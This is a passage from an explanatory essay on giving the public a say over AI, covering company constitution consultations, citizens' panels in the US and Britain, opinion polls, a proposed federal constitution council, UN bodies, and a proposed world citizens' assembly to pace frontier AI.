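A body can also have considerable power without representing the public. Meta did not design its Oversight Board to be democratically representative, but the board makes binding rulings on whether individual posts should stay up. *Democratic AI is Possible* rates those rulings at L4 and the board's broader policy advice at only L1.

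A higher level is not always better, because a company could bind itself to a badly informed decision. The framework therefore also examines whether participants are representative, know enough and have time to deliberate, whether the company can bind itself, and whether the public trusts the process. Anthropic's participants voted without discussing the statements with each other, and OpenAI's ranked answers without weighing the wider consequences, so both companies would have had reason to hesitate to make these results binding. A citizens' council that heard evidence before selecting a constitution would have a better claim to decide.

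### Why a say over manners is not a say over building

Even a binding vote on a constitution would cover only how a model behaves. Anthropic's participants were asked "What rules should our AI follow?", which assumes that the company will build the AI. If a participant had written that the company should not build a more powerful AI, the researchers would probably have removed the statement, because they excluded requests that a change to the constitution could not fulfil. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover decisions about how a company is run and could distract from them.

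This leaves out the decision that matters most to the programmer in Manila. A polite, impartial and accessible model can take over the work she does for clients as easily as a rude one can, perhaps more easily, because people will like using it.

The patient in Nairobi has more to gain from rules about behaviour. The public constitution includes a principle against helping with unlawful acts, and a model that always followed it would refuse to help hackers attack his hospital. But training does not always work, and OpenAI says its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. Hackers may also find a way around the rules or use a different model. If the company never built a model able to help with such an attack, he would not have to rely on its training, although a competitor's model could still put him in danger.

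*Democratic AI is Possible* gives three conditions that strengthen the moral case for sharing a decision with the public: it affects third parties, they cannot easily opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify a democratic process. Decisions about a chatbot's tone meet these conditions poorly, because users who dislike the tone can often ask for a different one or switch to another product. Rules on political persuasion meet them better, since propaganda can change an election for people who never use the chatbot. The decision to build a much more capable model meets all three, but none of these exercises covered it.

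The same methods could help the public decide larger questions, such as what safety standards a model must meet before release, as the framework's designers suggest. A company could promise to follow a standard set by a well-informed panel. It would then risk losing business to competitors that had made no such promise, which is a good reason to put the standard into law. The designers argue that companies should not wait for governments, which are slow, know less about the technology and may be undemocratic themselves. That justifies starting with companies, but one company's panel cannot stop another company from building a model that fails the panel's standard.

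## Citizens' panels on AI in the United States and Britain

A citizens' panel gives a small group of ordinary people evidence to study and time to argue before they reach a view. The Americans who voted on Anthropic's principles never discussed them with each other, and the company decided what to ask. In late 2023, independent organizers held a panel on AI in the United States and another in Britain, although neither government had promised to act on the results.

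### How a citizens' panel works

Citizens' assemblies, citizens' panels and deliberative polls differ in size and length, but they all choose their members in roughly the same way. Organizers invite a random sample of the population and then hold a lottery among the people who accept. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) calls the resulting group a "mini" version of the place its members come from.

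Organizers have to adjust the lottery for who volunteers. If 400 people accept an invitation to a 40-seat panel and only 40 of them are under 30, a simple lottery would produce about four young members, although that age group makes up a fifth of all adults. The organizers can instead reserve eight seats for under-30s, which gives each young volunteer a one in five chance of a seat and each older volunteer about one in eleven. They can balance sex, region, education and party in the same way. But people who accept an invitation probably enjoy discussion more than people who ignore it, and these quotas don't correct for that difference.

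The members then read briefing materials, question experts and talk in small groups, where a facilitator stops anyone from dominating. At the end they write recommendations and usually vote on them. Organizers often pay members for their time.

Ireland has used panels on same-sex marriage and abortion, and France on climate change. Paris, Brussels and Copenhagen have made them a permanent part of city government, according to *From Clicks to Consensus*.

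### The US Public Assembly on High Risk AI

The US assembly met by video over eight days in October 2023. Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University organized it with the Center for New Democratic Processes, according to Brookings, the Washington think tank that hosted the launch of the results that December. *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* (Zhang, 2024) describes forty members from 21 states, ranging from college students to retirees and from across the political spectrum. Eight computer scientists and ethicists gave evidence. The members examined four kinds of AI system, which used people's search histories, health records, photographs of faces and administrative data.

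The panel members saw benefits and dangers in the same systems. AI could help doctors diagnose patients, but it could also misdiagnose them or discriminate against marginalized groups. Face recognition could improve public safety but invade people's privacy. The members held users responsible for misusing AI, but more of them wanted to hold developers and the organizations that deploy AI accountable when it causes harm. A majority wanted government agencies and courts, rather than developers, to determine who was accountable.

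They also agreed that a violation of human or civil rights is a serious harm even when the system is "technically correct". That principle would cover the hospital algorithm that underserved Black patients.

By the end, nearly all members said they knew enough to explain what AI is and does. This is weak evidence of learning, because people who have spent eight days on a subject are likely to feel informed about it. Testing them before and after would have been more convincing.

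Zhang urged federal agencies, especially those President Joe Biden had asked to regulate AI, to hold more assemblies. Zhang also wanted public research funders to pay for the assemblies to keep them independent of companies. Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI in January 2025, so its instructions no longer applied to the officials most likely to follow this advice.

### Britain's People's Panel on AI

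The British panel was much smaller, with eleven members of the public. An advocacy group recruited them to follow the AI Fringe, a series of open events that ran alongside the government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The summit itself was for governments, companies and invited experts. After four days of learning and discussion, the panel recommended a global body for AI that would include citizens as well as governments and experts, and a central role for citizens in Britain's own decisions.

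Computer Weekly's *Inclusive approaches to AI governance needed to engage public* reports that one member, Margaret Colling, had never expected to have "any cohesive opinions" on such a technical subject. Her panel and the US one both suggest that people without technical training can discuss AI sensibly if they have time and information.

The recommendations had little visible effect. Two weeks after the summit, the organizers reported one mention of the panel, in an environmental group's account of an event, and asked readers to tell them about any others (Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6*, 2023). The following March, the government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, told a conference that she knew of no consultation process that gave the public a meaningful say over technologies such as AI.

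The panel did lead to an advisory panel of six people, which its organizers set up for a year-long research programme described in Connected by Data's *Public Voices in AI*. The six had some influence over researchers but none over ministers. In a 2025 Ada Lovelace Institute survey, 60% of British adults did not feel they had meaningful input into the government's decisions about AI. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* cites that survey in support of a permanent, properly funded assembly.

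### A larger experiment and the fate of Colorado's law

Panel members may change their minds because of news they read rather than the panel's discussions. A control group helps to separate the two effects. If support for a rule rises from 50% to 62% among members and from 50% to 54% among similar people who did not take part, the panel probably accounts for about 8 of the 12 points.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an experiment of this kind from October 2025. In it, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed the proposals in Colorado's AI law, which covered systems that help make decisions about people, for example in hiring, health care and housing. The control groups had 273 and 67 people. This design can measure the effect of deliberation far better than the US assembly could.

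Governor Jared Polis had reluctantly signed Colorado's AI law in 2024. At about the time of the Stanford experiment, he asked business, education and consumer-rights advocates to negotiate changes, and five months later they agreed on a replacement, according to TSS Colorado's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations*. The state had repealed and replaced the law by June 2026, as Rose (2026) notes in *Toward Representative AI Governance*. The advocates had organizations behind them and an invitation from the governor, which the Stanford participants lacked, however well they understood the law.

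The Center for International and Security Studies at the University of Maryland (CISSM) uses a method halfway between a poll and a panel. In the summer of 2025, its researchers gave 1,202 adults short briefings on several proposals, with the strongest arguments for and against each. Experts from both sides had checked the material. After reading it, 74% favoured a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. Republicans and Democrats differed by only two points. Overall support had been 81% a year earlier. Respondents read the material on their own, so the survey doesn't show how discussing it with each other would have affected their views.

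### Polls on regulation and trust

Ordinary polls also find broad agreement that the government should do more to regulate AI. In a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 Americans in October 2026, 76% said the government was doing too little, including 86% of Democrats, 68% of Republicans and 73% of daily AI users (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*). In a Navigator Research poll the same month, 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

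Polls show less clearly whom people trust to write the rules. CBS News (2026) found in May that two-thirds of Americans doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI. That month, Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reported that slightly more voters wanted the tech industry to have a great deal of responsibility than wanted the federal government to have it. Other polls found deep distrust of the companies.

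| Poll | What people answered | Companies | Federal government | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research | Which three bodies they most trust to regulate AI | 21% | 33% for a new AI agency | 48% for independent experts, 21% for an international organization |
| Agsten and Bruine de Bruin | Whom they do not trust at all to serve society's interests on data centres | 71% | 59% | |
| Fox News | Who should have a great deal of responsibility | 54% | 51% | 39% for state governments |

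These figures are compatible, because someone can want companies to take responsibility for AI without trusting them to do it well. Members of the US assembly had time to distinguish the two. They wanted developers to be held accountable, with agencies and courts deciding when developers had failed.

Polls also let people express wishes that may conflict. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that 64% held that view in an October AP-NORC poll. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most people wanted to slow AI down but also wanted the United States to develop it faster than China. A treaty might achieve both, or the country might have to choose. Respondents did not have to say what they would give up, but a panel could spend a day on that question.

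The British panel's proposal for a global body is harder to compare with American opinion. Only 21% of Navigator's respondents put an international organization among their three most trusted regulators, and voters polled by Fox split 51% to 49% on whether to coordinate AI rules with other countries. The much higher support in the Maryland survey may come from the arguments people read or from its narrower subject, autonomous weapons.

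### What a poll, a panel and an election can each show

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, discusses alternatives to polling in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* (Tang and Frazier, 2026). Its introduction warns that polls indicate only broadly how the public might judge different proposals. Panels and elections capture some of what polls miss, but each has its own gaps.

| Method | Who takes part | What it can show | What it leaves open |
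|---|---|---|---|
| Poll | A large sample, for a few minutes | How common an opinion is now | What people would think if they knew more |
| Panel | A small sample, for days or weeks | What a varied group recommends after study, and why | Whether everyone else would agree |
| Election | Every citizen who chooses to vote | Who has the right to govern | What voters want on any single issue |

Election results are an especially poor guide to what voters want done about AI. In October 2026, 21% of Navigator's respondents put AI among the five issues they most wanted the president and Congress to focus on. That was three times the share in December 2025, but 61% chose inflation. Few people in the Associated Press-NORC poll thought either party was better at handling AI. A voter who wanted stricter AI rules might therefore have chosen a candidate based on the cost of living, or found no candidate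 who proposed such rules.

### Objections to citizens' panels

A panel's organizers decide much of what it can conclude. The US assembly considered four uses of AI, and the Stanford experiment concerned a law on automated decisions, so participants in both had little reason to discuss whether companies should build more capable models. Helena Hollis, a researcher with the group that ran the British panel, argues that asking what AI can do attracts only certain people, while anyone can answer a question about what kind of life they want. Organizers could reduce their own influence by letting members add topics and call their own witnesses. Pollsters also frame questions, and people polled by telephone have less opportunity to object than panel members do.

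The US assembly's votes are a poor estimate of national opinion because it had only forty members. The margin of error for a random sample is roughly 1 divided by the square root of its size, which is about 2 percentage points for the 2,980 people in the Southern California survey, 16 for forty people and 30 for eleven. A simple lottery for forty seats would also leave out a group that makes up 5% of the population about one time in eight. The members' reasons are more useful than their votes, since the strength of an argument for letting courts decide who is accountable does not depend on how many people made it. But the British panel had only eleven members and could easily have missed important reasons.

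Neither panel had a mandate from voters, who did not elect its members and could not remove them. Ireland dealt with this problem by having a citizens' assembly advise and voters decide. The assembly recommended legalizing abortion in 2017, and about two-thirds of voters approved lifting the constitutional ban in a referendum the next year. A national referendum on AI is not available in the United States, which has never held one on any subject, but a legislature could vote on a panel's proposals.

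The objection best supported by the British and American evidence is that panels have no effect. Rose writes that companies and governments treated many early efforts to consult the public on AI as "nice to have" and kept them apart from their main decisions. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticizes the focus on panels because they need people to act together only temporarily. The US assembly's forty members went home when it ended, whereas a union or campaign group would still have been there to ask officials what they had done.

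Government sponsorship helps, but it doesn't guarantee that a panel's recommendations will be adopted. In November 2026, about 150 people from all 27 EU countries gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on democracy, after discussions that included AI. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that the Commission will use them to "inform" its work. California began its own consultation on AI and jobs in May 2026. It first invited everyone to contribute online, and planned to follow this with live discussions among a smaller group that reflects the state's workforce. Random Lengths News' *Gov. Newsom Launches Engaged California Statewide* (2026) also describes the result as guidance for policymakers. Even a president's promise may not protect a panel's proposals. Emmanuel Macron told France's climate convention that he would pass on its proposals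 "without filter", but he then rejected some, and his government weakened many others.

### Frazier's People's AI Constitution Council

Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, would give a panel's decision financial consequences. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a People's AI Constitution Council that would choose the constitutions for models the federal government buys. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has suggested that democratic institutions might shape these documents but doubted that today's legislatures could manage it. Frazier thinks that many Americans would reject whatever Congress chose. The process would work as follows:

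1. A lottery picks a representative group of 100 Americans for two-year terms.
2. They spend three months learning about AI from materials that government and industry experts prepare. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models, would probably compile and check these.
3. AI companies and research organizations submit constitutions. Members of the public can submit one too if they collect 100,000 electronic signatures.
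4. CAISI analyses the submissions for missing parts and undue risks.
5. The Council selects three constitutions but does not write its own.
6. For the next two years, a developer that wants federal contracts must train its models on one of the three.

If AI advances so much that a constitution becomes inadequate, CAISI can call the members back and suggest amendments. The next Council can keep, change or replace all three constitutions.

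### Where the Council's power would come from

The Council's only leverage over developers would be that those who refused to comply would lose federal business. Frazier expects few to refuse, and thinks large firms and charities would also prefer models that meet the government's standard.

The first part of this may be too optimistic. In 2025 the US defence department awarded four AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each. That is small compared with the value of the leading AI companies, some of which are now worth more than $1 trillion. A company might give up such a contract if the constitution made its product less attractive to other customers. It could also train a separate model for the government, since Frazier would let developers keep selling models that follow other rules. The Council's influence on the models most people use would then depend on whether other buyers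 copied the government.

Relying on contracts has a legal advantage. McMullan and Frazier (2026) warn in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* that regulating the content of these documents raises free-speech problems under the First Amendment. The government has more freedom when it chooses what to buy, though the Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that it could not use funding conditions to control what recipients say outside the funded programme. A rule for the models that federal agencies buy would therefore be safer in court than a rule for everything a company sells, but it would change less.

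A president could create the rule by executive order, which the next president could cancel. A law would last longer, but it would need support from Congress, and Frazier considers Congress unsuited to the task.

### Where someone could capture it

The companies could influence the Council through the choices they offer it. If three leading developers submitted the constitutions they already use and the Council selected those, nothing would change except that the companies could claim public approval. The signature rule lets outsiders submit constitutions too, but it favours organized groups, and AI agents might be able to forge electronic signatures. Allowing the Council to reject every submission would give it some bargaining power.

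Letting developers choose among three constitutions also weakens the result, because they only have to meet the least demanding one. If two forbid a model from helping with any cyberattack and the third makes broad exceptions, a developer can choose the third.

CAISI would be an even more valuable target. Frazier stresses that CAISI would not select constitutions, but it would prepare the members' training, analyse their options, test the resulting models and decide when to recall the Council. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which answers to the president. McMullan and Frazier describe a broad federal effort over the previous year to dictate models' values, partly through rules on what agencies may buy. An administration with strong views on those values could try to steer the Council by replacing CAISI's leaders. Giving the Council independent staff and letting it choose its own witnesses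 would make this harder.

Lobbyists would also have two years to try to influence 100 people. Juries avoid most of this pressure because jurors serve briefly and a judge can isolate them. A secret ballot would help the Council by preventing a company from checking how a member it had bribed voted, but it would also hide members' votes from the public.

Chance in the selection of members matters more here than in an advisory panel, because the members' votes would decide the outcome. If Americans divided 55% to 45% between two constitutions, a majority of a random group of 100 would favor the less popular one about 13% of the time. At 65% to 35%, this would almost never happen. Requiring 60 votes would make choosing the less popular constitution rare in close cases too, but might leave the Council unable to choose.

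Like the companies' own consultations, the Council would control only how models behave, not whether anyone builds them, even if nobody captured it. The programmer in Manila and the patient in Nairobi could not serve on it, because its lottery would include only people in the United States. A world citizens' assembly could include them, but it could not withhold federal contracts.

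## Having a say at world level: the United Nations dialogue and a proposed world citizens' assembly

The United Nations (UN) is the one place where almost every government has an equal seat, so much of the effort to give the whole world a say over AI began there. In 2025 the UN set up a panel of scientists to report on AI and a yearly meeting to discuss it. Neither can make rules, and neither reserves seats for ordinary people. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale University, and Audrey Tang want an assembly of people from around the world to help decide how fast the most advanced AI develops.

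### The scientific panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence has 40 members, who serve for three years as individuals rather than as delegates of their countries. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that created the panel, calls for a yearly summary of existing research that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can warn governments of a growing danger but can't tell them what to do about it. The secretary-general proposes the members after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. There were more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of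 interest.

The resolution passed without a vote, but the United States demanded one on the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 countries in favour and two, the United States and Paraguay, against. The American representative called the panel and the yearly meeting a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The United States, which has the most advanced AI companies, can still ignore what the panel writes.

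The panel, co-chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa, presented its first report in July 2026. According to the summary in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. The report attributes the gap between countries to unequal influence over how AI develops, as well as unequal access to it. It also warns that clear evidence of a danger may arrive too late to be useful, which is the problem the precautionary principle is meant to solve. But the co-chairs declined to recommend any policy because they thought this would politicize the evidence. This probably helps the panel keep the support of governments that disagree about AI, but it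 leaves those governments without advice on how to act before the evidence is clear.

### Two days in Geneva

Under the resolution, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets each year for up to two days to discuss cooperation and share lessons. It makes no binding decisions, and its two co-chairs write a summary afterwards. Military AI is outside the remit of both the Dialogue and the panel, so neither can deal with a large part of the rivalry between the United States and China.

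The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. António Guterres, the secretary-general, said that it gave every country "a seat at the table", according to the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU (2026). Most countries sent delegations. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts 163 of them, along with more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 companies, campaign groups and other organizations. The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gave governments a two-hour session on the first morning, or about 44 seconds per delegation if all 163 had spoken, and gave everyone else one hour.

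Written comments offered more room, and the organizers received more than 1,500 submissions over six months. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries to obtain the computing power, skills and institutions they need to use and develop AI. Most other groups put safety first. Both aims affect basic rights, since capacity can help a poor country run clinics and create work, and safety protects its people from attack. But self-selected submissions can't show whether people in poorer countries share their governments' priorities.

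The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four broad points on which the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, found agreement: AI has great promise if countries weigh its risks and build capacity; large divides remain between countries; human rights, and children in particular, need protection; and no government, company or institution can govern AI alone. None of these points concerns how fast companies should develop AI or which systems they should not build.

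A second Dialogue will meet in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs will consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities, which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to both the Dialogue and the panel. Tanner and colleagues point out that the panel's members serve until 2029, but the Dialogue has no mandate to meet again after New York unless the General Assembly extends it.

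### How poorer countries take part

Both bodies must have one co-chair from a developing country and one from a developed country. The resolution also requires the secretary-general to seek geographical balance on the panel. According to the list of nominees in IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*, the 40 members come from 37 countries. India has one member, as does Saint Kitts and Nevis, which has fewer than 50,000 people. Eight members are from Africa, including one each from Burkina Faso, Ethiopia and Uganda, which are among the world's poorest countries. But at the time of their appointment, 23 members came from countries that the World Bank classed as high-income. About a sixth of the world's population lives in high-income countries.

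Kenya and Peru have no members on the panel, while the Philippines has a co-chair, Ressa. This gives the programmer in Manila less of an advantage than it seems, because Ressa sits as an expert and has no duty to speak for Filipinos.

At the Dialogue, the patient in Nairobi depends on the Kenyan government to raise his concerns. Delegates from poor countries can struggle even to get there, because the resolution provides no travel budget. It only encourages governments, companies and foundations to pay, as long as they do so publicly. An AI company could therefore fund some of the people who attend to discuss how to regulate it.

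Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, called for these countries' "fair inclusion" in shaping AI. In its statement *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, an organization of developing countries, asked for money and measurable progress to back up earlier promises.

Giving countries equal votes is also only a rough substitute for giving people an equal say. In the General Assembly, the smallest two-thirds of member countries together have only about 8% of the world's population. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, has no seat.

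Powerful countries can also work on AI outside the United Nations. At their June 2026 summit, the leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies had lunch with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other AI companies. Kenya, India, Brazil, Egypt and South Korea joined parts of the summit as guests. China is setting up a World AI Cooperation Organization. By July, 29 countries had agreed to establish it. The United States, which sent only a White House adviser to speak in Geneva, leads Pax Silica, a group of 24 signatories that works on supply chains for chips and AI.

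### Guterres's deadline and the Paris Call

On 23 November 2026 Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Such a framework could give the UN its first real influence over frontier AI. But a secretary-general can't make governments negotiate, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the deadline. The New York Dialogue falls about halfway through that one-year period and would be an obvious place to start, if the United States and China were willing.

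A smaller group had already made its own promises on 9 November, when six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* notes that the text has no deadlines or common limits on risk.

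The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Google and Meta had already accepted outside auditors in the White House Accord, so their absence doesn't show that they reject all outside checks. The two governments' absence is a bigger weakness, because companies in their countries control about nine-tenths of the computing power the UN panel counted. OpenAI and Anthropic can keep their promises without the US government's signature, but six mostly smaller countries can't force an American company to do so.

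### The Citizens' Track

The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to bring ordinary people into meetings like the one in Geneva. About 30 organizations support it, including the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain, the Aapti Institute in India and Ugandan Women in AI. Connected by Data, which ran Britain's People's Panel, is its interim secretariat.

The campaign wants communities around the world to hold assemblies on AI and send the results to international bodies. According to the summary in the Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, those bodies should create "docking points", places in their work where officials hear and consider the assemblies' conclusions. For example, if an assembly in Nairobi found that local hospitals couldn't afford to defend themselves against AI-assisted attacks, a docking point would let one of its members present this finding in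 New York. The campaign asks funders to pay for the local assemblies and the institutions that would link them to world meetings, and organizers to share good evidence and materials.

The campaign launched its report around the time of the Geneva meeting. On 31 July it published recommendations for the next Dialogue, with practical steps to support a citizens' track. In September it held workshops, online and in the United States, to design a toolkit for community assemblies. It also hopes to influence the AI summit that Switzerland will host in Geneva in 2027.

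A docking point is only consultation on Arnstein's ladder, and the officials who listen at the Dialogue can't decide anything. The campaign's claim that participation "cuts through geopolitical and corporate gridlock" seems too confident after what happened to the British panel and the French climate convention. Local assemblies could still be useful whatever happens at the UN, because residents who have discussed AI for several weekends know better what to ask of their mayor.

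A representative sample of world opinion would require a lottery among all of humanity. Community assemblies would not provide one, because they would meet wherever someone found the money and the organizers.

### The companies say they want to slow down

The latest proposal for a world lottery responds to a change in what AI companies say about the race between them. In July 2026, more than 1,000 of their employees signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace" the automated development of AI. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when anyone in a country, or in the world, develops AI above a specified level of ability.

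On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the essay that Türk welcomed. Days earlier, a researcher had resigned from the company, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. According to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*, Amodei had hoped that companies would compete to be safer, but wrote that such competition was no longer enough. He promised independent evaluators ongoing access to Anthropic's systems, much like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise within hours, and Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right."

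None of them announced a slower schedule. Each has reason to worry that a company slowing down alone would lose customers and influence to the others, and that a country doing so would lose its lead.

### Why Landemore and Tang call the race a stag hunt

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) describes a race among American companies inside a larger race between the United States and China. The larger race protects the smaller one from binding rules, because companies and officials answer proposals for such rules by saying that China would win.

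People often describe such races as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other side does. Landemore and Tang think both races are closer to a stag hunt, which takes its name from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the others go hungry. Nobody prefers the hare, but a hunter will settle for it if he doubts that the others will stay. For AI, the stag is AI developed slowly enough to be made safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

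Numbers make the difference easier to see. Suppose Washington must choose between holding back and racing without knowing what Beijing will do, and Beijing faces the same choice. Washington's payoffs, in arbitrary units, might be as follows.

| | Beijing holds back | Beijing races |
|---|---|---|
| **Washington holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Washington races** | 3 | 3 |

If Washington thinks Beijing will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3. Holding back is therefore worthwhile only if *p* is at least 75%. If *p* is 70%, holding back is worth 2.8, so Washington races, even though both governments would be better off if neither did.

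If the value of racing while Beijing holds back changes to 5, and the other numbers stay the same, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Washington does better by racing whether Beijing holds back (5 against 4) or races (3 against 0). Washington would therefore race even if it trusted Beijing completely, and only a penalty for racing or a larger reward for restraint could change that.

A shared slowdown therefore depends on whether each side prefers it to a lead. Landemore and Tang say that each side should, because a lead "might ruin everyone, the leader included". A government that thinks there is a serious chance of losing control of AI would probably agree, but one that thinks the danger is exaggerated may see world leadership as the best outcome. Donald Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins" (quoted in Hendrix 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is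 Moving Too Fast*). If Trump meant it, Washington prefers a lead, and evidence about the danger might do more to change its choice than assurances about Beijing.

The inner race has more players, which makes trust harder. With the payoffs in the table, a company with four rivals needs to be 75% sure that all four will hold back. If their choices were independent, it would have to be about 93% sure of each rival.

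### What an assembly would add to technical verification

In a stag hunt, players cooperate without being forced if they are assured that the others are cooperating too, so Landemore and Tang see no need for a world government with power over AI. Technical verification provides part of this assurance, through inspections and measurements that show whether a company or country is developing AI faster than it agreed to.

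Verification can raise each side's trust in the other and reduce the harm if that trust is misplaced. If inspectors would catch Beijing cheating early enough for Washington to resume racing, holding back alone might be worth 2 to Washington instead of 0. Washington would then need to be only 50% sure that Beijing would hold back.

Anthropic and OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators is a start. But the companies would hire the evaluators and set the thresholds themselves, which may not convince a rival company and is even less likely to convince the Chinese government. The thresholds are also hard to compare. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) reports that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set a level of ability that calls for extra caution, but that they have no common benchmark.

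Landemore and Tang therefore want both verification and a witness whom all sides can believe. They propose a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of the AI companies and national governments. Its members would own no shares in the companies and take no instructions from the governments.

Such an assembly could not inspect a data centre or judge for itself whether a test of a model was sound. It would depend on specialists, and a government that distrusted them would have little reason to trust the assembly. It could more plausibly add a public judgment about how much risk is acceptable, which can't be settled by measurement. A judgment from people in many countries would be harder to dismiss as one competitor's attempt to hold back another.

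A world citizens' assembly, like a national one, would be too slow to judge each new model, but it could set limits in advance, including which warning signs should trigger a slowdown in the AI race. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* adds that the assembly could later review whether officials had acted legitimately.

### From a chatbot survey to a world assembly

The idea is older than the September statements. Landemore and Tang had already argued for choosing citizens by lot with Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*. By 2025 a Global Citizens' Assembly was being organized, with climate change as its first subject, according to Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*

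Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published in August 2026, worked out how the public could take part in three stages, in case there is too little time for the best method:

1. Chatbots ask hundreds of millions of users what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it. AI models turn the answers into a draft constitution within months.
2. People from many countries discuss the draft with each other online, with AI facilitators, and correct it.
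3. Countries hold their own citizens' assemblies, and referendums where possible. A world citizens' assembly then approves, changes or replaces the draft.

The first stage is technically feasible. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta AI each have around a billion users a month, and in one week Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 people in 159 countries. Meta has tried something like the second stage, with online discussions among nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries about bullying in virtual reality.

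Landemore admits that chatbot users may not represent humanity. Some 2.2 billion people are still offline and would have no part in the first draft. Landemore also cites an Economist investigation that found AI models' values are often more extreme than people's, with some more secular or individualist than those of any society. A model that summarized the world's opinions might skew the summary towards those values. The companies would also be running a consultation on how to limit their own products. Landemore compares the draft to early democratic constitutions, which men wrote without women and later generations corrected. But those corrections took a century or more, and the plan exists because AI may not leave that much time.

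Much would depend on how the final assembly's seats were allocated. If a lottery gave everyone in the world the same chance of one of 100 seats, India would have about 18 members, China 17 and the United States 4. Kenya would have only an even chance of having any member. A thousand seats would almost guarantee Kenya several, but would cost much more in travel and interpreting. Taiwan, which can't take part in the General Assembly, could take part in proportion to its population. Beijing would probably object if the UN convened the assembly, as Landemore suggests.

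### Whether it could move Washington or Beijing

Landemore doesn't expect the resulting constitution to be legally binding. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce directly but which governments and campaigners have cited for decades. She adds that countries refusing to take part could lose access to joint safety research and favourable arrangements for chips and computing power.

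Those penalties would work best against countries that need such help. The United States already has most of the world's AI computing power, so a coalition without it would have little to withhold. Medium-sized countries could gain more by pooling their resources, but this would take years to affect either leader. The declaration is also a discouraging precedent in one respect, because it took decades to gain much of its influence.

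The US government's position in late 2026 gives little reason to expect a quick change. It voted against a scientific panel that has no power to recommend policy, so it is unlikely to welcome an assembly that takes positions on how fast American AI should advance. Public opinion is a more promising route. Hendrix compares five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Members of Congress might use a world assembly's conclusions to support a bill that their voters already wanted. An opponent could reply that only four of every hundred assembly members were American and that foreigners should not set US policy, so the assembly's claim to represent humanity could make it less persuasive in Washington.

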